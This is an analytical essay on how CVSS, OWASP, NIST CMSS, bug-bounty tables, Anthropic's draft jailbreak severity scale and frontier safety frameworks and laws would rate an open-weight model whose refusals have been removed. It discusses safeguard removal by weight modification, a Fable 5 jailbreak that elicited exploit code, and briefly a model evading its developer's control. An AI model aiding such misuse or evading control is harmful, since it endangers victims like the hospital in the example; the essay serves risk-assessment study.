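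The integrity metric measures whether an attacker has made a system's information untrustworthy to the people who rely on it. The fraudster relies on his copy of Model M, and it does what he wants, so it has not lost integrity in this sense. A defender of the higher scores could reply that FIRST also counts any "other negative outcome" of an attack. A model that will write malware is a negative outcome, but not one that the integrity metric measures.

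An assessor could raise the score further by counting the harm to the hospital that the fraudster later attacks. This changes the scope, and a hospital that loses its computers suffers a High loss of availability. The formula for a changed scope gives (3.99 + 2.52) × 1.08 = 7.03, which rounds up to 7.1, or High. But FIRST restricts impact to direct, predictable outcomes that the assessor is confident an attacker can achieve. Someone who has just removed Model M's refusals still has to get working malware, find a way into the hospital's computers and run the malware there. The weakness he uses to get in may also have its own CVSS score, which already includes the hospital's loss.

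### What the base score leaves out

CVSS rates flaws that an attacker could use to harm a system. With a modified open-weight model, the attacker owns the system and the victims are outside it. The CVSS definitions weren't written for this situation, so assessors have to decide how to apply them, and they get different scores for Model M.

None of the eight metrics depends on what the model can do, so choosing one reading and applying it consistently wouldn't solve the problem. The modified Model M gives more correct dangerous answers than the best earlier open model, but both would get the same CVSS score. A tiny model that can barely write a working program would also get that score if its refusals were as easy to remove.

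CVSS also gives very little weight to whether anyone can fix the problem. Version 3.1 has optional temporal metrics, which adjust the base score for circumstances that change over time. The assessor multiplies the score by 0.95 if the maker has issued an official fix, and by 1 if no fix is possible. On the reading that gives Model M a base score of 4.0, a fix that reached every copy would lower the score to 3.8, so the developer's inability to recall the model accounts for 0.2 points.

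The other two temporal metrics cover how mature the attack tools are and how confident people are that the vulnerability exists. Safeguard removal deserves the top value for both, because working tools are public and researchers have repeatedly confirmed the problem. The top values have a multiplier of 1, so they don't change the score.

FIRST's specification for CVSS lists threats to life and property among the factors organisations should consider separately from the score. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) notes that version 3.1 came with a clarification that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". The same article reports criticism that version 3.1 represented human safety poorly, a problem version 4.0 was meant to address.

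### Does CVSS v4.0 fix the problem?

Version 4.0 drops the single scope metric and has assessors separately rate damage to the vulnerable system and to any "subsequent system" harmed as a result. It also replaces the formula with a ranking. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and used their answers to set the scores.

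Assessors using the subsequent system metrics must still limit themselves to a reasonable outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve, even though these metrics seem well suited to the hospital. Scoring the damage to each system separately makes it easier to record harm that spreads from one computer to another. But a later crime that needs its own planning and its own way in is still not a direct effect of editing a file.

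The new safety metric covers injuries to people and has two forms. The product's maker can fill in the supplemental form, but that form never changes the score. Model M's developer could therefore warn that injuries are possible and still publish a score of 0.0.

Only an organisation that uses the product can fill in the version that does affect the score. FIRST reserves it for a technical vulnerability that damages the integrity or availability of the user's system and could predictably cause at least a major injury. Model M meets neither condition when its owner modifies it. Also, the only user who could adjust the score is the fraudster, who has no reason to rate the danger he poses to other people. The hospital can't adjust it because it doesn't run Model M.

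These metrics do help when the owner is the victim. Suppose a clinic uses Model M to draft medication instructions, and an attacker secretly replaces its copy with one that recommends dangerous doses. The clinic's system has lost integrity and patients may be injured, so the clinic can use the safety metric and get a meaningful score.

Version 4.0 is slightly worse than version 3.1 at showing that nobody can fix the problem. It removes the multiplier for whether a fix is available. It adds a supplemental metric for how much effort a response takes, but that metric doesn't affect the score.

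### NIST's misuse scale and the OWASP Risk Rating

If what Model M's developer has released is best described as feature misuse, NIST's Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS) should suit it better than CVSS does. LeMay and colleagues adapted CMSS from an earlier version of CVSS and gave more weight to context.

Their main example is the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP), which computers on a local network use to find one another. Computers trust ARP replies without checking them, so an attacker on the network can send false ones and block or intercept traffic. This vulnerability has a base score of 4.8. The score falls to 3.7 after an adjustment for how rarely attackers do this to typical systems and for the limited remedies available. It then rises to 5.4 for an organisation that has many vulnerable computers, has no local remedy and particularly needs its data to be accurate. LeMay and colleagues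 treat differences below 0.5 as insignificant, and both changes are well above that.

Remedies also count for more in CMSS than in CVSS. The CMSS weight for an organisation's own remedies ranges from 1.0 (none) to 0.4 (strong), whereas an official fix in CVSS v3.1 only reduces the multiplier to 0.95.

CMSS adjusts the score according to how common the vulnerable feature is among an organisation's own computers, which is the wrong context for Model M. A hospital that has never installed Model M would count as having no exposure, but it is just as open to an attack that someone else planned with the model's help. CMSS also counts only direct effects, so the assessor again has no impact to score.

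The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, takes a broader approach in its Risk Rating Methodology. An assessor rates eight factors for likelihood, each from 0 to 9, and averages them. The assessor also rates eight factors for impact, but averages the four technical ones and the four business ones separately, and uses the business average if there is enough information to judge it. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. A grid then combines the likelihood and impact levels into an overall rating.

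Model M's likelihood would be high on most readings, because the model and the removal tools are public and the developer can't detect their use. The technical impact factors resemble those in CVSS, and the business factors include financial loss and harm to reputation. If the technical factors are all zero and the assessor can't judge the business damage, the impact is low, and the grid rates high likelihood with low impact as Medium. If the developer expects a scandal that would badly damage its business, the business average replaces the technical one, so the impact is high and the overall rating becomes Critical.

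The OWASP method gives Medium or Critical for a case that CVSS, on its best reading, scores at 0.0. They differ partly because OWASP's grid never gives a zero rating when likelihood is high, and partly because OWASP's rating includes likelihood, while CVSS's base score is meant to represent severity. The Critical rating here reflects what the developer stands to lose, not the danger to the hospital, so a developer that expects no scandal would get a lower rating for the same model.

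OWASP has also been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Its 2025 draft combined a CVSS score with points for features of AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or running programs. The draft is a poor fit for model weights on their own, because Model M gains most of those features only when someone connects it to tools. The CVSS part of the score also has the problems described earlier.

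Published severity ratings for threats to language models need similar care. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences and assigns each type of threat a severity level. It covers attacks against systems that use language models and leaves the consequences of misuse out of scope. A severe rating in such a review is a warning to the company running the model, and an assessor shouldn't use it to rate the harm a modified model might do to people.

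### How Microsoft and bug bounty operators rate harmful output

Companies that receive reports about AI products have had to decide how to handle harmful answers that CVSS doesn't cover. Microsoft's 2023 post *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* treats a report as out of scope if an attacker manipulates a model and only the attacker sees the result. The severity is higher if other users see the manipulated answer or if the answer affects decisions about them.

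Under this approach, a fraudster who gets malware from a hosted model has not found anything Microsoft would rate as a vulnerability. Microsoft does treat direct changes to a model's stored weights as tampering, an existing category in its severity scheme, but that category covers only Microsoft's products and customers. It does not cover the fraudster's own copy of Model M or the hospital, which is a victim but not a user. Microsoft says out-of-scope problems can still matter and asks people to report them through ordinary product feedback, so a missing severity rating shows only which team handles the report.

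In bug bounty programmes, companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, and the severity rating usually determines the payment. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) describes how the bounty operator Intigriti rates problems in AI products. Intigriti uses CVSS when someone breaks into a system through an AI product, for instance by tricking a shop's chatbot into revealing another shopper's order. For harmful output, Intigriti and its customer draw up a separate severity table based on the outcomes the customer most wants to avoid. Hateful text is worse in the marketing for a children's book than on an internal company page, but a CVSS score wouldn't reflect the difference.

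Barlow argues that payments should depend on how bad, repeatable and exposed the harmful outcome is, with little credit for a clever jailbreak. This is a better starting point for Model M than CVSS, because a modified copy that complies 97% of the time is highly repeatable even if its safeguards were removed crudely. But Intigriti sells these tables to companies and designs them around what an incident would cost the customer. Two developers could rate the same modified model differently because one has a more valuable brand, and neither rating would depend much on how many hospitals could be attacked.

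### Combining CVSS with a separate measure of harm

An assessor could use CVSS to rate only exploitability and base the impact rating on the attacker's goal. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, do this for a medical assistant built on a language model. They map the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal, such as leaking patients' records, and use CVSS to estimate how feasible each step is. They propose this partly because Bahar and Wazan had found that CVSS v3.1 scores vary too little when assessors apply them to individual attacks on language models.

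For Model M, safeguard removal would be one step on a path that ends with the hospital losing its computers. The assessor would record an exploitability of about 2.5 out of 3.9 for that step and rate the hospital's loss separately. This records the harm at the hospital, where it happens, which none of the CVSS readings does without interpreting the rules loosely.

The exploitability score of 2.5 is probably too low. CVSS scores local attacks lower than network attacks on the assumption that fewer people can carry them out, but everyone who downloads Model M has local access to it. Scoring this as a network attack would raise exploitability to 3.9. With either choice, the score would be about the same for most open-weight models, since tampering worked on every model in the Waterloo and FAR.AI tests. Nearly all the difference between models would therefore have to come from the separate rating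 of harm.

One candidate for that rating is the severity scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), which grades an AI agent's actions from L0, for no harmful effect, to L6, for a series of harmful actions that get progressively worse. The levels in between depend on whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people and whether it gives an attacker lasting access. In one test, a defence appeared to reduce successful attacks from 40% to zero, but one run still reached L4 because the agent, no longer able to email the attacker, invited him to a calendar event instead.

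The tests were small, with 410 runs, but they show that a scale based on consequences can detect harm that a count of successes misses. The scale still wouldn't grade Model M in the fraud case, because it applies to actions that an agent takes with its tools, and the fraudster himself runs the malware that Model M writes.

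## Can a scale made for jailbreaks rate a model anyone can modify?

An assessor who wants to rate Model M by the harm it could do needs a scale that measures what an attacker gains from the model. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026, comes closer to this than CVSS. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based mainly on how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have.

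CJS covers ways of prompting a model, not changes to its weights, so it applies to Model M only by analogy. Used this way, it can place Model M at either end of the scale, depending on what other models can already do.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

CJS grew out of a dispute about one jailbreak. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI in cyber defence. Three days later the US government issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

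The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the day of the order, describes the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so most of what is public about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which has a strong reason to play it down.

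Anthropic's main defence was that other models could give the same help. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could do both, so anyone could have got the same help from a model that no government order could withdraw. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admits that it knew very little about the specifics.

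The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also announced that it was drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, because developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first and governments had no agreed point at which to act. The scale's main idea is that a jailbreak matters only to the extent that it enables more than what is already available, which is the argument Anthropic had just used in its own defence. The idea may still be right, but it should be tested on cases other than Fable 5.

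### How CJS produces a rating

The draft that Anthropic published in July scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
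| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

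Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4 and concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak scores lower if it mixes many useless answers with the good ones, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart. Skill in using language models falls under ease of weaponization instead, so a jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to operate could still score 4 for capability gain if it then finds flaws that no other tool can find.

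El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) explains that the breadth score depends on whether the technique works for one prompt, one type of prompt or everything the user asks afterwards. Ease of weaponization, it says, depends on whether someone could automate the technique and build it into an application. Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) reports that discoverability has a middle step for techniques that ordinary security testing would find.

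The assessor adds the four scores, and the total falls into one of five bands: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). According to Mitchell, Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and its example of CJS-0 is a harmless demonstration of SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials.

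Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, but doesn't give a number. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. It would therefore be a mistake to average CJS levels or to treat two CJS-2 findings as equal to one CJS-4.

Two further rules can override the sum. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak that adds no capability could still score fairly high just because it is well known and easy to use.

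The other rule lets assessors raise the level when the sum seems to understate the danger, but never lower it. One listed reason is a single very dangerous result, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Another is that the jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Assessors can also raise the level if the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other unfixed problems. The draft allows other reasons and sets no limit on how far assessors can raise the level.

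### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how much a jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools can do. It imagines a model jailbroken to find the flaw. In two versions of the example, the jailbreak works in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it. The jailbreak gives an attacker a new ability, so it gets a serious rating.

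In the remaining version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each version, and only the baseline, the set of tools already available, has changed.

A company that never updated its logging software could suffer as much from Log4Shell today as in 2021, and Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The zero applies only to the jailbreak, which no longer gives attackers any help they don't already have. Severity in this sense is different from severity in CVSS.

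The example also clarifies the rule against lowering a level. Within one assessment, an assessor can't use judgement to mark a jailbreak down, but a later assessment can start again with a stronger baseline and get a lower total. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and preferably a list of the tools the assessor compared.

### Scoring Model M

To apply CJS to Model M, an assessor has to treat safeguard removal as a jailbreak technique. The scale was not designed for this, but its four questions still make sense for a modified copy, and three are easy to answer.

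| Axis | Modified Model M | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Complies with 97% of dangerous cyber requests | At or near the top |
| Ease of weaponization | The user asks in plain language, but may have to retry because 40% of the answers are wrong | Near the top |
| Discoverability | Removal tools and finished copies are public | Top |
| Capability gain | Depends on what other tools can do | 0 to 4 |

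These high scores would hardly vary between open-weight models, so the difference between one model and another has to come from capability gain.

CJS compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have. For the modified copy of Model M, these include a modified copy of the best earlier open model. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the modified Model M answers 582 correctly and the modified earlier model answers 485, a gain of 97. Comparing it with the released version of Model M, which answers 12 correctly, would overstate the gain as 570. The score for the gain depends on which requests make up the 97.

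Suppose both models can do all the tasks and their mistakes are random. An attacker who asked the earlier model the same question five times would then get at least one correct answer 96.4% of the time (1 − 0.515⁵), compared with 98.7% for Model M (1 − 0.418⁵). Model M would save him only a few retries, so a capability gain of 0 or 1 would be reasonable. He would still have to recognise the correct answer with either model.

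Now suppose the 97 extra answers are for tasks that the earlier model always fails, such as finding serious flaws in well-defended software. Retrying the earlier model wouldn't help. If no other available tool could do these tasks, and the answers were as good as an expert's, the capability gain could be 4. Both cases have the same percentages in a test report, so an assessor needs the results for each task as well as the overall rate.

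| What Model M adds | Capability gain | CJS result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that existing tools can't already do | 0 | CJS-0, and scoring stops |
| The same tasks with slightly less effort | 1 | Well up the scale |
| Expert-level work that no other tool offers | 4 | CJS-4 |

The jump between 0 and 1 is the weakest part of the scale for this purpose. The other three scores count only when this one is at least 1, and if they are at the maximum, a 1 here puts the total only three points short of the highest possible. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether saving a few retries is worth one point, and that point would move Model M's rating from Informational to near the top.

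The lack of a fix could push the rating higher still. Anthropic was thinking of jailbreaks that take a long time to patch, and people who have already downloaded Model M can never be made to install a patch. An assessor who started at CJS-2 would have good grounds to move up to CJS-3. It is less clear whether a CJS-0 could be raised for this reason. The instruction to stop scoring suggests not, and it would be odd to call a model dangerous because nobody can take away abilities that attackers would have without it.

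A high rating is also less useful for Model M than for a hosted model. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations once it has confirmed the severity. Model M's developer can do nothing comparable to copies on other people's computers, so the rating would have to guide decisions before release. Nobody has jailbroken or modified the model by then, so the developer would have to modify a copy itself to find out what score to expect.

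CJS also covers only cyber misuse. Anthropic excludes fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another cyber element. The attack on the hospital therefore counts, but CJS would not rate a modified Model M for writing thousands of convincing scam letters or for helping with biological weapons.

### How open models lower the ratings of later jailbreaks

Once Model M is public, it becomes part of the baseline for every later assessment. Suppose someone then jailbreaks a hosted model and gets exactly the answers that the modified Model M gives. Before Model M's release, this jailbreak might have had a capability gain of 1 or even 4. Now it has none, so it is rated CJS-0, even though attackers have two ways to get the same help instead of one.

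Kimi K2.7 had this effect in the Fable 5 dispute, although closed models could produce the same output and would probably have settled the matter without it. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, provided a stronger case a few months later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic tested how often models could develop working exploits for the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times in 410 attempts and Claude Mythos 56 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate Anthropic test of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0% on that test.

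In June 2026, a Fable 5 jailbreak that gave the public Mythos-level exploit writing would have earned a capability-gain score at or near the top of the scale. After GLM-5.3's release, an assessor who accepted these results would have to score the same jailbreak much lower. The score might not fall to zero, because success rates on two tests don't show that GLM-5.3 can do everything Mythos can. Tom's Hardware notes that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power, which puts it out of many attackers' reach.

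The baseline affects what Anthropic tries to block as well as how it rates failures. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and as low-risk if other models or tools already can. It designs its filters to stop the high-risk kind. When an open-weight model gets better at finding flaws, some requests become low-risk, and Anthropic has less reason to block them. It considers this desirable, because defenders can then use Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that attackers could find anyway.

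The falling ratings make sense for a company deciding what to fix first, because blocking one route to help on a hosted service prevents little harm if anyone can download the same help. A government assessing the overall danger should read them differently. If most new jailbreaks in a year were rated CJS-0, hosted models may have become safer, or open-weight models may have caught up with them. The second possibility is worse than the ratings suggest, since a modified model has no operator who can monitor or ban its users.

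A scale can avoid this effect by rating answers without comparing them to other tools. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays people to report flaws in AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with a formula that doesn't include what other tools offer, so a new open-weight model wouldn't change the scores. But a jailbreak that repeats textbook information can get a high score, which is the problem Anthropic wanted to avoid.

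The same difficulty arises outside jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), months before the Fable 5 dispute, that a cyber capability that is advanced today may be commonplace later. Any threshold that refers to "advanced" abilities will shift in the same way.

### Criticism of CJS

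The most common complaint is that AI companies grade themselves. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers have a reason to understate severity, because admitting that someone has broken their safeguards damages their reputation. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, and he reports that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity. He and Barton-Cooper support CJS as a shared rubric. They want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic harms, and they propose that an independent body eventually do the grading.

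Open-weight models complicate this conflict of interest. The more capable a developer of closed models says its open competitors are, the less serious the jailbreaks of its own models appear. With its results for GLM-5.3, Anthropic both warns about a competitor and lowers the rating of future Fable 5 jailbreaks. There is no sign that Anthropic inflated the results, and Tom's Hardware reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already judged GLM-5.3 similar in level to Mythos. But it would be better if someone other than the developer chose the comparison models and ran the tests.

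Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that CJS does not account for where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak matters much more for a model that can control a company's computers than for a customer-service chatbot. The article also uses the history of CVSS to argue that severity scores work badly unless security teams combine them with evidence of real attacks.

Both objections are reasonable for hosted models but apply less to Model M. The attacker decides which tools to connect to his copy, so an assessor should assume he will choose the ones that serve his purpose. Evidence of real attacks would be valuable, but people can run modified models in private, so an absence of reports wouldn't justify a lower score.

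Resilient Cyber proposes that an independent organisation own the scale, and suggests merging it with OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author is a founding member of the OWASP project, so the suggestion isn't neutral, but the concern that every company will invent its own scale is fair.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic still called CJS an early draft in late November 2026. That month the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Business Standard's *Explained* describes it as an effort to create a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass cyber safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

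The new framework keeps essentially the same four axes but scores each from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood, then combines the two groups into one rating. A jailbreak scores 3 on scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack. Model M would easily meet that standard.

The most important change for Model M is that capability gain now acts as a ceiling as well as a floor. Under CJS, a tiny gain adds three high scores to the total. Under the Forum's framework, a tiny gain should keep the rating low, however public and easy the technique is. This would remove most of the jump between 0 and 1, but also make the choice of baseline even more important.

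A modified open-weight model can fit both the highest and lowest ratings on the capability scale. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as a model without safeguards, and a 0 means that it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. The modified Model M is a model without safeguards, so it fits the description of a 3. If the best earlier open model were equally capable once modified, Model M would also fit the description of a 0. The Forum probably intends a 0 in that case, because it considers a jailbreak unimportant for this rating if attackers can get the same results elsewhere.

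The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored 0 can still be harmful, and that companies should deal with it through their platform's policies and standard cybersecurity ratings. That works for a hosted service, but downloaded copies of Model M have no platform. The standard cybersecurity rating is CVSS, and the best-supported CVSS score for removing the model's safeguards is 0.0.

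## How do developers' frameworks and laws grade the harm?

AI developers' safety frameworks start from the harm, whereas CVSS has nowhere to record what happens to the hospital and CJS rates only what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. A company names outcomes it wants to prevent, such as an attack that kills many people. It then sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it must add stronger measures or hold a model back. California, New York and the European Union have put similar ideas into law.

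METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares 12 companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include capability thresholds, limits on deployment and protection of the weights against theft. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that nearly all published frameworks set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most frameworks assume that the developer keeps the weights to itself, so they are awkward to apply to Model M.

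### Deaths, money or ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version used the same dollar figure but gave no number of people, only "many individuals". These figures describe the harm the framework addresses, but a model's level depends on thresholds that OpenAI bases on what the model can do.

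When OpenAI introduced the current version of its framework, it explained that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create new ones. For cyber misuse, a model reaches High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. This wording appears in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which collects several companies' cyber thresholds. A model reaches Critical if it can do such things against well-protected systems with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, after preliminary tests, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level.

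Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also bases its thresholds on ability. A model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It reaches a higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The other thresholds concern misaligned AI systems and automated research. No threshold is written for cyberattacks, so Model M's cyber score doesn't place it on this scale.

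In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and assesses how much a model would contribute to each scenario. The cyber outcomes all involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and they include scams run on a huge scale, which CJS mostly leaves out. Meta doesn't say how many casualties count as large-scale, but it is more exact about ability. One scenario involves vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find.

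These documents often use vague wording. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* quotes Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which requires enough uplift (added help for an attacker) to cause extra harm "at severe scale". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same complaint about "meaningful uplift" in biological weapons, a phrase it says identifies the right concern but has no number that would let different people enforce it consistently. Bengio and colleagues report that xAI instead sets its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks. Anyone can check these scores, but they are useful for grading harm only if the benchmarks measure it well.

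Laws are more precise about deaths and money. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
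- a model evading its developer's control

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, but specifies no number of deaths. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories set their own "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and explain how they use them to decide what is acceptable.

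| Framework or law | Unit of severity | Safeguards on or off? | Is open release separate? | What crossing a level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Ability, with deaths and money in the background definition | Off | No separate threshold | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Ability | Off for the threshold, on when arguing that the model is safe | No, but it covers stolen weights | Stronger safeguards, but no unconditional promise to stop |
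| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Ability, with harm at "severe scale" | Off for the threshold, on when arguing that the model is safe | No separate threshold | Tighter security for the weights, and a safety case before release |
| Meta, version 2 | Casualties and money, through scenarios | Off, then on for residual risk | Same levels, but a new report if a closed model becomes open | High: no release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Critical: limits on development too |
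| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (July 2026) | Unacceptable outcomes in each field | Off for capability | In a companion framework | Yellow: stronger safeguards and authorisation. Red: restrictions on development and release |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Each signatory chooses | On, but they must withstand tampering | The method of release affects which safeguards are adequate | No release until the risk is acceptable |
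| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Not specified | No separate threshold | Nothing automatic: developers publish their frameworks and report serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Deaths or serious injuries, and money | Not specified | No separate threshold | Duties similar to California's |

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

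Several entries may soon change. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes new safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. It relies on isolated test environments and on monitoring how people and programs use a model, neither of which would protect anyone from a downloaded copy of Model M.

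Anthropic and Meta have both weakened their promises. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that a careful company that pauses while others continue may leave the world less safe. In the previous version of its framework, Meta promised to "stop development" of a critical-risk model that it couldn't make safe. It now says it will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

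The word "catastrophic" also has different meanings within one company. Anthropic uses it for dangers such as existential threats, and says it deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. OpenAI wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties, and warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If a model ran a cyberattack by itself and the attack killed 60 patients, the harm would be catastrophic under SB 53 but far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An assessor who reports that Model M poses "no catastrophic risk" should therefore say whose definition they used.

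### How the frameworks treat safeguards and other models

Meta explains most clearly how it counts safeguards. It usually tests a version of the model without them, assigns a risk level, adds safeguards, and then judges the residual risk. For Model M, it would start from the modified copy's 58.2% rate of correct dangerous answers rather than the released version's 1.2%. If that put the model at High, Meta could release it only with safeguards that lowered the risk to moderate. Refusals would help little in an open release, because modification removes them.

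OpenAI also tests for capability with a version that hardly ever refuses, and before releasing gpt-oss it tested copies it had deliberately trained for misuse. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers the theft of weights but not their publication. At the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor stolen weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Publishing the weights gives everyone what a thief would get, so an open-weight developer whose model crossed that threshold could hardly make this argument unless the danger came from something other than the weights.

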